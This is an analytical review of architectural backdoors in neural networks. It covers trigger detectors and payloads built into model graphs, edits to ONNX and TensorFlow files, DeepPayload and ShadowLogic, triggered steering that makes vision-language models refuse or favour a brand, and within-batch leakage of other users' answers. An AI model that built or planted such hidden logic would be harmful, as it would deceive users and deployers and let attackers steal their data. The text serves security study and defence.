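Langford and colleagues argue that every successful architectural backdoor has to detect the trigger, carry a signal to another part of the network, and use the signal there to change the result. They classify backdoors by how each step works, with two kinds of detection, three kinds of signal path and two kinds of goal (targeted or untargeted), which makes twelve types.

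Detection has to start from data whose meaning the attacker knows in advance, which Langford and colleagues call a "semantically meaningful representation". The raw input is the obvious choice, but the attacker can also use the model's own class scores or the output of pre-trained layers that the developer keeps frozen, since those layers can be studied beforehand. One of their examples modifies the image classifier GoogLeNet with a backdoor that reads only the class scores and is meant to activate on images that share features with classes 0, 1 and 2. The printed code adds three times the combined score of those classes to class 3, so the model can never predict any of the three, and a developer who tested them would notice.

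An operator-based detector contains no hard-coded constants. The preprint includes one made almost entirely of pooling layers, which recognises a 2 by 2 checkerboard. Let white be 1 and black be −1:

- Take the larger value in each column, then the smaller of the two results. This gives 1 if both columns contain a white pixel.
- Take the smaller value in each row, then the larger of the two results. This gives 1 if at least one row is entirely white.
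- Multiply the two numbers.

The product is −1 only if both columns contain white and neither row is all white. Of the sixteen possible black-and-white patches, only the two checkerboards meet this condition. The other fourteen, including straight edges, give 1, so this detector avoids the main weakness of the earlier formula. An operator-based detector can compute the constants it needs while the model runs, for example by subtracting the input from itself to get 0.

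A constant-based detector stores fixed numbers in the graph, such as a copy of the trigger and a mask that blanks out the rest of the image. The constants can also be the weights of a complete second network, so an attacker could train a detector for something too complicated to write as a circuit, such as a dog, and freeze its weights. The detector would survive retraining from scratch as long as the developer's software treats the stored numbers as constants and doesn't reset them.

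The signal can take one of three routes through the network. A separate path gives the signal its own connection, as in the original checkerboard attack, so the network's other operations can't corrupt it. A shared path runs through the network's own layers, where the signal mixes with the ordinary data, so the attacker has to design a signal that does no harm when the trigger is absent. An interleaved path leaves the main network and rejoins it several times, with a partial detector at each stage. Langford and colleagues consider interleaved backdoors hard to build and potentially very hard to find.

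Langford and colleagues built all twelve types and measured how much each slowed the model and how many lines it added to a minimal definition.

| Path and goal | What the payload does | Extra running time (operator / constant) | Extra lines of code (operator / constant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, targeted | Changes the output | 6.0% / 4.6% | 7 / 8 |
| Separate, untargeted | Corrupts internal values | 5.4% / 4.3% | 6 / 9 |
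| Shared, targeted | Makes the data resemble the target class | 11,380% / 4.5% | over 100 / over 100 |
| Shared, untargeted | Destroys the input | 3.5% / 4.4% | 6 / 8 |
| Interleaved, targeted | Acts at several points | 7.7% / 6.2% | 20 / 16 |
| Interleaved, untargeted | Acts at several points | 8.0% / 6.4% | 22 / 15 |

Targeting a chosen class is easy on a separate path, because the payload can change the final scores directly. It is much harder on a shared path, because the signal has to pass through layers whose weights the attacker doesn't know. The signal must therefore be something that any well-trained network would assign to the target class. One solution would be to replace the marked image with a stored picture of a truck. Storing the replacement as a constant takes many lines but little time. The operator-based version can't store anything, so it has to compute the replacement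 on every run. This made the model about 115 times slower, which any user would notice, and Langford and colleagues add that it needs an exceptional amount of memory.

Interleaved backdoors need two to three times as many lines as most of the others. The number of extra components they need also grows with the size of the network, while for separate-path types it stays the same.

Langford and colleagues report median increases of 5.4% in running time and nine lines of code. These are the lower of the two middle values among twelve results. Averaging the two, as is usual, gives 5.7% and twelve lines. By either measure, the typical backdoor is small enough to overlook in a model definition of several hundred lines.

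Childress and colleagues present a different list of twelve types as an adaptation of this taxonomy, but most of their categories depend on where the attacker gets in, such as the compiler, the export tool or an automated architecture search. The same backdoor can therefore appear in both lists. For example, an operator-based, separate-path backdoor could enter through any of those routes.

### Results on CIFAR-10

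All twelve types succeeded on 100% of triggered images and caused no loss of accuracy on clean ones. The tests mainly used ResNet18 networks and CIFAR-10 photographs. For each type, Langford and colleagues also trained a clean network from the same random seed, and its finished weights matched those of the backdoored network bit for bit.

Perfect scores are less surprising here than for a learned backdoor, because a logic circuit either computes the right function or doesn't. The experiment therefore mostly confirms that the code works as predicted. All the experiments used the checkerboard trigger, so the claim that the method works for any pattern depends on the gate construction.

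The identical weights also depend on the choice of trigger, because they imply that the detector never fired on a training image. It would fire more often with other patterns. If every pixel were randomly black or white, a given 3 by 3 pattern would match one or two of the 900 positions in an image on average. Checkerboards are rare in photographs because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but a plain white square would appear in many pictures of the sky.

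Langford and colleagues also tested detectors that are slightly wrong on clean images. They trained three of the designs for ten epochs with average errors of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 in the detector's output. Even the largest error lowered accuracy by less than 2%. The networks had different weights from the clean version, but a user could see this only by training a clean copy for comparison.

### Adding the backdoor after training

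If a detector returns exactly zero on clean inputs, the attacker doesn't have to add it before training. The added operators leave every clean result unchanged, so weights trained for the original network work equally well in the modified one. The original checkerboard design lacks this advantage.

To test this, Langford and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs, reaching 92.96% accuracy. They then loaded its weights into networks with backdoors, without further training. Perfect detectors did not reduce accuracy. The table gives the accuracy on clean images for three operator-based designs with imperfect detectors.

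| Design | Error 0.001 | Error 0.01 | Error 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared path, targeted | 92.97% | 93.01% | 90.76% |
| Separate path, untargeted | 92.96% | 92.96% | 92.96% |
| Interleaved path, targeted | 92.97% | 92.96% | 93.06% |

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a difference of 0.01 points is a single image. The small gains in the table therefore mean very little. The only clear loss is 2.2 points, for the shared-path design with the largest error. That design alters the data passed to the rest of the network, so its errors affect all later computation.

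An attacker could therefore download a popular trained model, add a few operators and publish the result with the original weights. A developer who compared only the weights with those in the official release would find them identical.

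## How is hidden logic added to a finished model file?

An attacker can add hidden logic to a finished model by editing the computation graph in its file. This doesn't work on every model file because some formats store only weights, not the graph.

### What the main formats store

An ONNX file holds both the graph and the weights. Each node names the values it takes in and the values it produces, and matching names are the only record of how the graph is connected. An attacker can therefore start a new branch at the model's input without altering any existing node, and has to change a name only where the branch rejoins the model. The nodes' own names are optional under ONNX's specification and serve only for diagnostics, so the attacker can give the extra nodes harmless-looking names or none.

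TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, can save a model in the SavedModel format, a directory that stores the graph in one file and the weights in a separate folder. TensorFlow produces the graph by running the developer's Python function and recording its operations. It saves this record but not the Python code. TensorFlow's *Using the SavedModel format* explains that the recipient can run the model without the original code and, in simple cases, fine-tune it. Whoever saves the model can also mark some weights as frozen, which keeps them off the list of weights to train. An attacker could use this to protect a trained detector from fine-tuning.

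TFLite is a compact format for phones and other small devices. Google's *Welcome to LiteRT overview* says these models are now called LiteRT models, though the files still end in .tflite. TensorFlow's published schema for the format lists about 200 built-in operators, including comparisons, a logical AND, an operator that selects between two values, and an If operator. An attacker therefore doesn't need custom operators.

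Safetensors, a format designed by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, stores only weights. The header lists each table of numbers by name, with its number type, shape and position in the file, as Hugging Face's documentation shows. The numbers follow the header. For the small cat-and-dog network in the first section, the file would contain W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ with their twelve values. It would not record the two multiplications or the ReLU between them, so the developer's code has to supply those operations.

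| Format | Stores a graph | Stores weights | Where hidden graph logic can be |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONNX | Yes | Yes | In the file |
| SavedModel | Yes | Yes, in a separate folder | In the file that stores the graph |
| TFLite | Yes | Yes | In the file |
| Safetensors | No | Yes | Only in the code that builds the model |

PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes the safetensors format as secure because loading a file can't run code. A safetensors file also can't carry an edited graph. However, the weights may still contain a backdoor, and the format doesn't protect a developer who downloads the model's code from the same attacker.

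### DeepPayload: a trained detector inside phone apps

Li and colleagues edited models inside Android apps, where an attacker can extract the model file but doesn't have the training data or the original code. Their program converts the compiled file back into a graph and adds the bypass and mask described in the first section. The bypass first resizes the image, because the attacker doesn't know in advance what size the model expects. The program then writes a file that the app can load in place of the original.

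The detector was the difficult part because Li and colleagues wanted the trigger to be a real object in front of a camera. Such an object can appear at any size, angle or brightness, so a test for exact pixel values would fail. Instead, they trained a small network with 30,625 parameters. At several layers, it keeps only the strongest response to each learned feature anywhere in the picture. These responses cover regions ranging from 7 by 7 pixels at the first of these layers to 91 by 91 at the last, which lets the detector find both small and large versions of the object.

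To train it, they took five photos of the trigger object and 13,394 images from ImageNet, a large public collection. They randomly resized, distorted and brightened the trigger before blending it into each image. They also blended an unrelated picture into copies of the images, so that the network would not react to everything that looked out of place. Training took about an hour for each trigger.

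Thirty volunteers then took indoor, outdoor and face photos, with and without the trigger objects. In the table, precision is the share of the detector's alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of photos containing the trigger that the detector recognised.

| Trigger object | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert icon on a phone screen | 97.4% | 89.3% | 93.5% |
| Handwritten letter T | 98.0% | 58.1% | 78.5% |
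| Face mask | 85.7% | 73.2% | 81.0% |

Li and colleagues give the backdoor's success rate as 93.5% in their abstract, but this is the detector's accuracy, which also counts the clean photos it correctly ignored. The attack success rate is the detector's recall, which was 89.3% for the easiest of the three triggers and 58.1% for the handwritten letter.

False alarms matter too, because each one replaces the model's normal answer with the attacker's. Judging from the published percentages, the alert-icon detector fired on about 2% of the clean photos and the face-mask detector on about 12%. When Li and colleagues added the alert-icon detector to five standard image classifiers, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points and prediction time rose by less than 2 milliseconds. They didn't repeat this test with the face-mask detector, which would presumably have reduced accuracy far more.

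They then looked for vulnerable apps. Of 43,507 apps from Google Play, 116 contained a TensorFlow or TFLite model, and the program produced a working backdoored version of 54 of them. Twenty-one of these had more than 100,000 downloads, including a payment app with over 100 million. "Working" here means that the app ran normally with the altered model and didn't crash. Li and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor itself in only three apps:

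- A traffic-sign app reported a marked stop sign as "no stopping".
- A cash reader for blind users identified a marked 20-euro note as 500 Hungarian forints.
- A face-login app mistook a person holding the trigger for someone else. Such apps turn a face into a list of numbers and compare it with the owner's list. The attacker stores the owner's list in the graph as the answer to give, which requires a photo of the owner.

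The attack failed on 62 apps. Of these, 34 would not run after being repackaged, 18 had models that the program couldn't decode, and 8 used models that didn't take colour images. In the other two, the images were in a number format that the detector couldn't handle. Li and colleagues consider only the check against repackaging real protection and attribute the other failures to their prototype.

The figure of 54 apps therefore shows how easy it is to edit the files, but not how easily an attacker could reach the apps' users, who would have to install the altered copy. Li and colleagues suggest other routes, such as intercepting a model that an app downloads while running, but didn't test them at scale.

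### ShadowLogic on image models

In October 2024, Schulz and colleagues at HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI models, described a similar way to edit trained models and named it ShadowLogic. They worked mainly with ONNX files. They called the method novel and didn't mention DeepPayload, which is more than three years older. Their detectors are simpler than DeepPayload's because they are made of comparisons and need no training.

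Schulz and colleagues began with ResNet, which sorts images into 1,000 classes. The detector checks whether any pixel is almost pure red, and the payload adds a large number to the score of class 0 ("tench", a fish). (They write that they set the constant in the payload to 0, but a payload multiplied by 0 would add nothing, so they presumably mean the class number.) They tested eleven pictures, including dogs, a parachute and a hammer. With a red square in the corner, the edited model labelled all eleven as tench. It labelled the unmarked versions correctly, and the original model labelled both versions correctly.

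The demonstration used a square, but a single pixel can trigger the detector. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that pixel must have a red value of at least 250, a green value of at most 2 and a blue value of 0. The model would therefore also classify a clean photo containing one such pixel as a tench. Like the checkerboard detector, this one depends on how the developer scales the pixels. If the values run from 0 to 1, no pixel can reach the red threshold.

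In another version, the trigger was the model's own output. Whenever ResNet classified an image as a German shepherd, the added logic changed the label to Pomeranian. The attacker doesn't have to mark the image, but the model can no longer output "German shepherd", so anyone who tested that class would notice.

Schulz and colleagues also edited YOLO, a system that finds several objects at once in a picture or video. When the edited model detected a person and a cup in the same scene, it left the person out of its results, so a burglar could avoid detection by carrying a cup. Because YOLO already recognises cups, the attacker gets a physical trigger without the photos and training that DeepPayload needed. However, the trigger detector depends on YOLO's weights. If a developer retrained the model on different objects, the output positions that used to mean "person" and "cup" would mean something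 else.

These demonstrations show that the edits work, but they don't measure how reliably. Schulz and colleagues gave no success rate over a full test set, and they stated that the YOLO backdoor caused no loss of performance without giving figures. They also claimed that ShadowLogic backdoors persist through fine-tuning, but reported no test of this. (They modified a language model as well, which the next section covers.)

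### Testing persistence through conversion and fine-tuning

HiddenLayer published such a test in August 2025 in *Persistent Backdoors* (Ring and Divyanshu, 2025). The test used a small image classifier that answers "person" or "not person", as a security camera might run. Ring and Divyanshu asked ChatGPT to add a backdoor to the model's definition in PyTorch, a widely used training framework. The resulting detector checks for a red square of 2 by 2 pixels in the top left corner of the image. If it finds one, the payload replaces the model's scores with fixed ones that strongly favour "not person".

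Ring and Divyanshu exported this model to ONNX and then converted the ONNX version to TensorRT, NVIDIA's format for running models quickly on its processors. The backdoor still worked after each step, as expected, because a converter should produce a graph that computes the same function, including the extra branch. Conversion could still disturb a detector by changing how the model represents numbers, as the two incompatible phone apps suggest, but Ring and Divyanshu don't report which number format their TensorRT version used.

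In this test the logic started in the source code, but in the October demonstrations it was only in the ONNX file, so exporting the model again from clean source code would remove it.

For comparison in the fine-tuning test, the researchers made a second model with a backdoor in its weights. They trained the clean model further on data in which 30% of the pictures of people had a red square and the wrong label. They then fine-tuned both backdoored models on clean data.

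| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no backdoor | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| ShadowLogic | 76.77% | 100% |
| ShadowLogic after fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Weight-level backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Weight-level backdoor after fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

The original model (top row) has no backdoor but still scores 36.16% for trigger success, presumably because it fails to detect the person in about that share of marked pictures even without one. After fine-tuning, the weight-level backdoor (bottom row) scored 35.68%, about the same as the original model, so it had disappeared. Ring and Divyanshu understate this when they write that it had "more than halved" and would weaken further with longer training.

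ShadowLogic's 100% is what its design predicts, because the detector compares pixels with fixed values and the payload comes after the last trainable layer.

Ring and Divyanshu's results support the claim that their architectural backdoor survives fine-tuning, but they don't show that every weight-level backdoor would vanish as quickly as the one they tested. That backdoor was weak from the start, with a 74% success rate and a loss of more than nine points in accuracy, far worse than BadNets on traffic signs. Ring and Divyanshu also tested only one small model and didn't report how long they fine-tuned it or whether they repeated the experiment.

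They also did not retrain the model from scratch. Childress and colleagues write in their survey that ShadowLogic persisted "even after full ImageNet retraining", but neither of these HiddenLayer posts describes such an experiment. The October post reports no retraining, and the August test used a different dataset, Visual Wake Words. The August backdoor would very probably survive retraining if the developer kept the altered definition, for the same reason it survived fine-tuning.

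### The backdoor lasts only as long as the graph

All of these results depend on the victim keeping the attacker's graph. In the August test, the clean and backdoored definitions have the same trainable layers, so a developer could load the backdoored model's weights into the clean definition and get the original model back, with 76.77% accuracy and no backdoor. The developer wouldn't need to retrain the model or know about the backdoor. Ring and Divyanshu did not test this. They call the added logic a "permanent bypass", which is accurate for a camera that runs the supplied file unchanged but wrong for a developer who rebuilds the model.

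HiddenLayer has a commercial reason to emphasise persistence, and its August post ends by recommending its own scanner. But the measurements are plausible, since they match the results expected from the graph's arithmetic.

Some common kinds of fine-tuning also discard part of the graph. To adapt a classifier to new classes, developers often replace its last layer and train the new one. In the ResNet demonstration, the payload acts on the 1,000 class scores that this layer outputs. A developer who cut the graph just before the layer would therefore remove the payload too, and the detector would have no effect. The August test didn't include this case, because the model kept the same two answers throughout. An attacker could put the payload in an earlier layer, but later weights might then cancel it, as in the checkerboard attack.

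Rebuilding requires a clean definition of the model from a source other than the attacker. For a standard network such as ResNet, developers can get one from a well-known library. For an unusual model that comes only as an ONNX file or a SavedModel, they may have no clean definition and would then have to fine-tune the graph they received. Users of a phone app have even fewer options because they can't see or replace the model. The app's developer has the original but may never learn that altered copies exist.

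An attacker who expected some victims to rebuild could plant a second backdoor in the weights.

### Operators that reach files or the network

TensorFlow graphs carry a further risk because some of TensorFlow's own operators can read and write files or send data over a network, and a SavedModel can contain them. ONNX's specification excludes this risk by defining a graph as free of side effects. In *My model is malware to you*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found 1,083 TensorFlow functions that remain in a saved model and used 20 of them to build four attacks, which leaked a file, revealed the user's IP address, ran arbitrary code and opened remote access to the computer. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) points out that operators with obvious names, such as ReadFile, would attract attention, so researchers look for less conspicuous ones with the same abilities. According to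 *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), these attacks take effect when the model processes an input, so a user who loads the file safely is still at risk when first using it. The attacks can steal data from the computer while the model's answers stay correct, so a sandbox without access to files or the network would help against them, though not against DeepPayload or ShadowLogic.

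## What can hidden graph logic do in language and vision-language models?

Hidden graph logic can make a language model refuse harmless questions, or make a vision-language model name the wrong brand of car in a photograph, whenever a particular word appears in the prompt. The image classifiers in the previous sections give one label per picture, so a payload could only change that label. An attacker can change more when the model writes sentences, and the hidden logic can also detect a trigger more easily in text than in an image.

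### Detecting a trigger in text

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a whole number from a fixed list. The graph receives these numbers, so a detector for the word "image" only has to check whether that word's number is in the input. A longer phrase needs one check for each token.

Briglia and colleagues make this check without an If node, using a method from Langford and colleagues. Their detector subtracts the trigger token's number from every token number in the input. The difference is 0 for a match and at least 1 in absolute value for any other token. A steep S-shaped function turns 0 into almost exactly 1 and all other differences into less than 10⁻²¹, and the detector returns the largest result. On clean inputs, that result is too small to affect the model.

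Token numbers have no brightness or scale, so the preprocessing problems of the image detectors don't arise. But the detector depends on the tokenizer, and retraining the model with a new one would probably give the trigger word a different number. Fine-tuning normally keeps the old tokenizer because the model has already learned what each number stands for.

A text trigger can also be invisible to a reader. In one experiment, Briglia and colleagues replaced the "o" in "of" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same but produces different token numbers.

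### Shifting the model's internal state

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, scoring every token in its vocabulary at each step. A payload that raised one token's score, as the classifier attacks raise the score of a class, would control a single word. To control a whole answer this way, the payload would have to track its place in the sentence. Changing the internal values from which the model computes the scores is simpler.

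For each token, the model holds a list of numbers, often several thousand, which its layers update. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in these numbers, as Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* Moving the numbers in that direction makes the concept more prominent in the model's output. Researchers call this activation steering and have used it to study honesty and writing style, among other things.

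Briglia and colleagues make the shift depend on a trigger:

φ̃ᵢ(x) = φᵢ(x) + s · T(x).

This is the h + T(x) · s pattern from the first section, where h is now φᵢ(x), the internal values after layer i, and the fixed list s is the steering vector. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) had already described steering a language model through its architecture, along with attacks that leak data between users.

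The attacker computes s before releasing the model, from a set A of prompts that involve the concept and a set B of prompts that don't:

s = λ(μ_A − μ_B),

where μ_A and μ_B are the average internal values for each set and λ sets the strength. Suppose the internal state has only two numbers. Two prompts in A give (4, 1) and (2, 3), with an average of (3, 2). Two prompts in B give (1, 0) and (1, 4), with an average of (1, 2). The difference is (2, 0), so with λ = 2 the steering vector is (4, 0). The second number varies a lot from prompt to prompt, but the variation has nothing to do with the concept and averages out.

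The sets can be small. Briglia and colleagues used 32 pairs of prompts to create a vector that makes the model refuse. Each pair had one request that the model refuses and one ordinary request.

### Why the calculation includes a black image

This attack targets vision-language models, which take an image and a question together. Briglia and colleagues therefore paired every prompt in both refusal sets with the same plain black image when they computed s.

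A vector computed from text alone may point in a slightly wrong direction, because the layers are not linear and the difference between refused and ordinary requests can change when a picture is present. The black image would be unnecessary if leaving out the picture shifted all the internal values by a constant amount, since subtracting the averages removes anything that is the same in both sets.

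The table gives the share of triggered questions that each model refused, with s computed both ways. FineVision and TextVQA are collections of questions about images.

| Model and strength | Test | Text-only vector | Vector with black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, λ = 2 | FineVision | 64.8% | 98.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, λ = 2 | TextVQA | 92.3% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, λ = 1 | FineVision | 59.2% | 100% |
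| Qwen3-VL-8B, λ = 2 | FineVision | 98.5% | 100% |

Briglia and colleagues say the visual input is critical to the calculation. That fits their results for LLaVA, where the text-only vector did not exceed 64.8% on FineVision at any strength they tried. But for Qwen3-VL, doubling the strength of the text-only vector nearly closes the gap.

Increasing the strength λ doesn't always raise the refusal rate. At λ = 3, LLaVA's refusal rate on FineVision fell to 12.9% even with the better vector, because too large a shift disrupts the model's ability to write.

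### Refusals, false judgements and brand bias

Briglia and colleagues tested three changes to the answers of the two question-answering models. The figures are attack success rates at the strengths they selected.

| Effect of the trigger | Trigger word | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a harmless question | image | 98.7% to 99.8% | 100% |
| Calls a harmful picture harmless | image | 100% | 100% |
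| Calls another make of car a BMW | car | 99.8% | 99.1% |

The refusal tests covered more than 26,000 questions, so the high rates are not due to a few lucky examples. The result for harmful pictures is harder to interpret. The model was asked whether a picture was harmful, every test picture was harmful, and any answer beginning with "No" counted as a success. A payload that only pushed the model towards "No" would also score 100%. The steering vector came from comparing harmful and harmless pictures under that same question, so it may well encode the answer "No" instead of a changed judgement of harm. Testing the trigger on harmless pictures, or with the question reversed, could distinguish between these explanations.

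For the brand attack, Briglia and colleagues compared the models' internal values for 50 pictures of BMWs and 50 of other cars. They then tested the backdoor on 7,517 pictures of other makes. An answer counted as a success if it contained "BMW" and not the true brand. A model can meet this criterion even when its output is incoherent, as Qwen3-VL did when it scored 100% at strength λ = 4, so they chose λ = 3 for it. The attack on LLaVA worked best at λ = 2, and its success rate dropped to 0% at λ = 4. An attacker therefore has to tune the strength for each model and each goal.

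Briglia and colleagues report that clean accuracy did not change in any of the question-answering tests, as the formula predicts. These results apply to prompts without the trigger word. "Image" is common in questions about images, so a user who asked "What is in this image?" would set off the refusal payload by accident, and the developer would soon hear about it. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would need a rarer trigger, such as the Cyrillic letter. "Car" makes more sense as a trigger for hidden advertising, because the advertiser wants the payload to act on ordinary questions about cars.

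### Changing the order of search results

In the retrieval test, a user types a description and the model BLIP ranks pictures by how well they match it. The payload shifts BLIP's internal values for the description towards "woman" or "man". Briglia and colleagues report these results for their preferred setting, with the payload at layer 6 of the text encoder and λ = 5.

| Direction of the shift | Trigger | Correct picture ranked first | First picture shows the target group |
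|---|---|---|---|
| Towards women | Absent | 34.8% | 15.2% |
| Towards women | Present | 11.7% | 65.1% |
| Towards men | Absent | 44.8% | 30.8% |
| Towards men | Present | 15.6% | 75.9% |

The trigger cuts the share of searches whose first result is correct by about two thirds. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because a search for a man can't have found the right picture if it returns a woman. To check whether the results still suited the rest of the description, Briglia and colleagues used the clean model to score how well the first result matched the query. The average score fell from about 0.50 to between 0.43 and 0.44, so the pictures remained fairly relevant.

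The attacker has to choose between a strong bias and believable results. Placing the payload in the last layers raised the target group's share to as much as 100%, but the correct picture almost never ranked first and the match scores fell much further.

### Safeguards and tool calls

Schulz and colleagues edited the ONNX graphs of the language models Phi-3 and Llama 3.2 so that a trigger phrase at the start of a prompt switched off the models' safeguards. They report an attack success rate above 60% on malicious requests. *Agentic ShadowLogic* (Divyanshu, 2026), a demonstration from HiddenLayer, altered the requests that Phi-4 sends to outside tools, using the model's own output as the trigger.

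### One text encoder in several services

Many services reuse the same text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers for the rest of the system. The image generators Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX-1 all use CLIP encoders, and the last two also use a T5 encoder. Hugging Face's transformers library defines these CLIP encoders in a single source file, so an attacker who altered that file could reach all three generators.

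Briglia and colleagues tested this with harmless picture captions and a vector for violence. When the trigger was present, a separate model detected violence in 27.0% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 52.4% from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 91.4% from FLUX-1, compared with about 0.1% or less without the trigger. Because the captions were harmless, a filter that checked only the prompts would miss the violent pictures, though a filter on the finished pictures could still catch them.

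The shared file contains the logic, but the attacker needs a suitable s for each encoder, because each has its own weights. The strength λ also varied, from 1 for the Stable Diffusion models to 8 for FLUX-1. Briglia and colleagues argue that one altered encoder could affect services as different as search and image generation. They base this on how developers share components, but their experiments used different components for these tasks and so did not test the claim directly.

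### Is the steering vector structure or data?

The attack's detector and addition are part of the graph, but s is data that the attacker derives from the trained weights. The attacker stores s with the weights as a buffer, PyTorch's term for numbers that it saves but does not train.

In their example, the code creates s as a row of zeros, which are replaced with the real values when the developer loads the supplied model file. The victim therefore has to use both the attacker's code and the attacker's model file, unless the attacker writes the values into the code. With the official weights, the altered code would only add zero, and a clean architecture would have no operation that uses the s values in the altered model file.

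Fine-tuning changes the layers around the detector and s but leaves both unchanged. Briglia and colleagues report no test of whether the attack still works afterwards. The closest evidence comes from Glass and colleagues, who built steering into the ordinary weights of five language models, with no trigger, and then fine-tuned every weight. One of their edits shortened the average answer from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. Further training with a reward model left the average at 59.4. Training on example answers raised it to only 68.6, but the effect varied by model. The three Llama models' answers stayed as short or got shorter, while Qwen3-14B regained about 70% of the lost length and SOLAR-10.7B regained all of it.

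Across all experiments, fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the weight edit on average. In the models that returned to long answers, fine-tuning worked around the edit. By analogy, a backdoor may lose its original effect even if its steering vector is untouched.

A triggered vector should be harder to train away than this comparison suggests. The edits that Glass and colleagues made affected every input, so training could correct their effects. As in the earlier image attacks, training can't correct a payload that never fires during training, so the effect can weaken only because the surrounding layers drift. A common trigger such as "image" would set off the payload during training, which could then correct it.

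Retraining from scratch would probably destroy the attacker's control over the result. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, trained the same small network several times on handwritten digits. The distances between digits in the network's internal values were about the same each time, but the positions differed, as if the whole arrangement had been turned or flipped. In the two-number example, the concept lay along the first number, so s was (4, 0). In a retrained network, the concept might lie along the second number, and adding s would do something unrelated.

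If the developer retrained the model but kept the tokenizer and the stored values, the detector would still fire, but the shift would no longer correspond to "refuse" or "BMW". At best for the attacker, it would disturb the answer unpredictably. Unlike the detector, then, the payload is not weight-agnostic. This is a small drawback in practice, because few developers can afford to retrain a model of this size.

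### Random noise as a payload

An attacker who doesn't need a particular answer can avoid this dependence on the weights. *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (Miah and Bi, 2024) adds random noise to a text classifier's internal values when the input tokens include the trigger words. The noise doesn't have to push those values in a particular direction, so it can do damage whatever the weights are. The model also can't be trained to subtract the noise, because it is different every time.

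They tested this on the language model BERT, fine-tuned for five classification tasks. The last column gives the accuracy of guessing each label with equal probability.

| Task | Labels | Clean text | Triggered text | Even guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 6 | 92.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% |
| News topics | 4 | 92.8% | 34.1% | 25% |
| Financial news topics | 20 | 86.2% | 9.3% | 5% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 2 | 94.0% | 54.4% | 50% |
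| Film reviews (IMDB) | 2 | 90.9% | 60.9% | 50% |

Without the trigger, accuracy was within about 1.2 percentage points of the unmodified model's on every task. With the trigger, it fell close to chance. Noise is a weak attack on tasks with two labels because a guess is right half the time. A payload that reversed the two scores would make nearly every answer wrong.

The module also adds a little noise to clean text, so the backdoored classifier occasionally gives different labels to the same sentence. An ordinary classifier doesn't do this at inference time.

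Miah and Bi tested whether the backdoor persists by fine-tuning backdoored models on new tasks, moving from one set of news topics to another, from general to financial emotions, and from IMDB reviews to SST-2. The trigger did about as much damage as before, although its effect was again weaker with two labels. A backdoor from poisoned training data lost most of its effect in the same tests.

Miah and Bi also claim that the attack survives retraining. Their evidence comes from a small transformer with about 500,000 parameters, trained from scratch with the noise module already in place. The trigger sharply reduced its accuracy on the tasks with more than two labels, as expected from the design, but the measurements look rough. On news topics, for example, the model without a backdoor scored 84.6%, while one backdoored version scored 100% on clean text. Nearly all the accuracies for that task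 are exact thirteenths, such as 11/13 and 4/13, which suggests that the test set had only 13 texts or a small multiple of that.

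## Can a backdoored graph leak one user's data to another?

A backdoored graph can leak one user's data to another if the server processes both users' requests in the same batch. The attacker puts a trigger in their own request, and the graph gives them a copy of the victim's answer, even if the victim's request contains no trigger.

A backdoored graph can leak one user's data to another only if it processes both users' data in the same run, which happens when a server uses batched inference. An inference graph keeps nothing between runs, so it can't save the victim's answer and output it later.

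### How a batch keeps users apart

Running a large model on one request at a time leaves much of the processor idle, so servers stack several requests into one table of numbers (a tensor), with a row for each request. The model processes the table in a single run, and the server sends each user their own row of the result.

Suppose that Alice and Bob both send pictures to the cat-and-dog network from the first section, and the server puts them in one batch.

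| Stage | Alice's row | Bob's row |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 2) | (−2, 4) |
| After the ReLU | (2, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Scores for cat and dog | (2, 1.5) | (1, 3) |

None of the five operators uses one row to compute the other, so Alice would get the same scores if Bob had sent a different picture or none at all.

An attacker could then add an operator at the end that divides every score by the largest score in the table. The largest is Bob's 3, so Alice receives (0.67, 0.5). The answer is still cat, and nothing looks wrong. But if Alice has a copy of the original network, she knows her first score should have been 2. Dividing 2 by 0.67 gives 3, which is Bob's highest score. Dividing each row by its own largest score would have leaked nothing about Bob.

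### Reading, overwriting and steering another user's answer

Küchler, Petrov and colleagues designed backdoors to mix rows and described them in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (May 2025, revised March 2026).

The attacker Küchler and colleagues describe must change the model's graph before the server loads it, for example by publishing an altered model or by working inside the company that deploys it. The attacker must also send the server a request that contains the trigger and lands in the same batch as the victim's. The attacker doesn't need access to the server itself, which the researchers assume works correctly. They also list a dishonest hosting provider as a possible attacker, but a provider can usually read its customers' requests without a backdoor.

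They describe three attacks on language models:

- Get copies the victim's output into the attacker's row. The victim still receives the normal answer.
- Set copies the attacker's output into the victim's row. The attacker asks the model for whatever text the victim should see.
- Steer shifts the model's internal values for the victim's request, as in the steering attacks of the previous section.

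Get and Set choose between two rows the way DeepPayload chooses between two answers. Without the trigger, the graph writes the attacker's own scores back into the attacker's row, and nothing changes. With the trigger, it writes the victim's scores there instead. The stolen text leaves the server as an ordinary reply, so a sandbox doesn't stop it.

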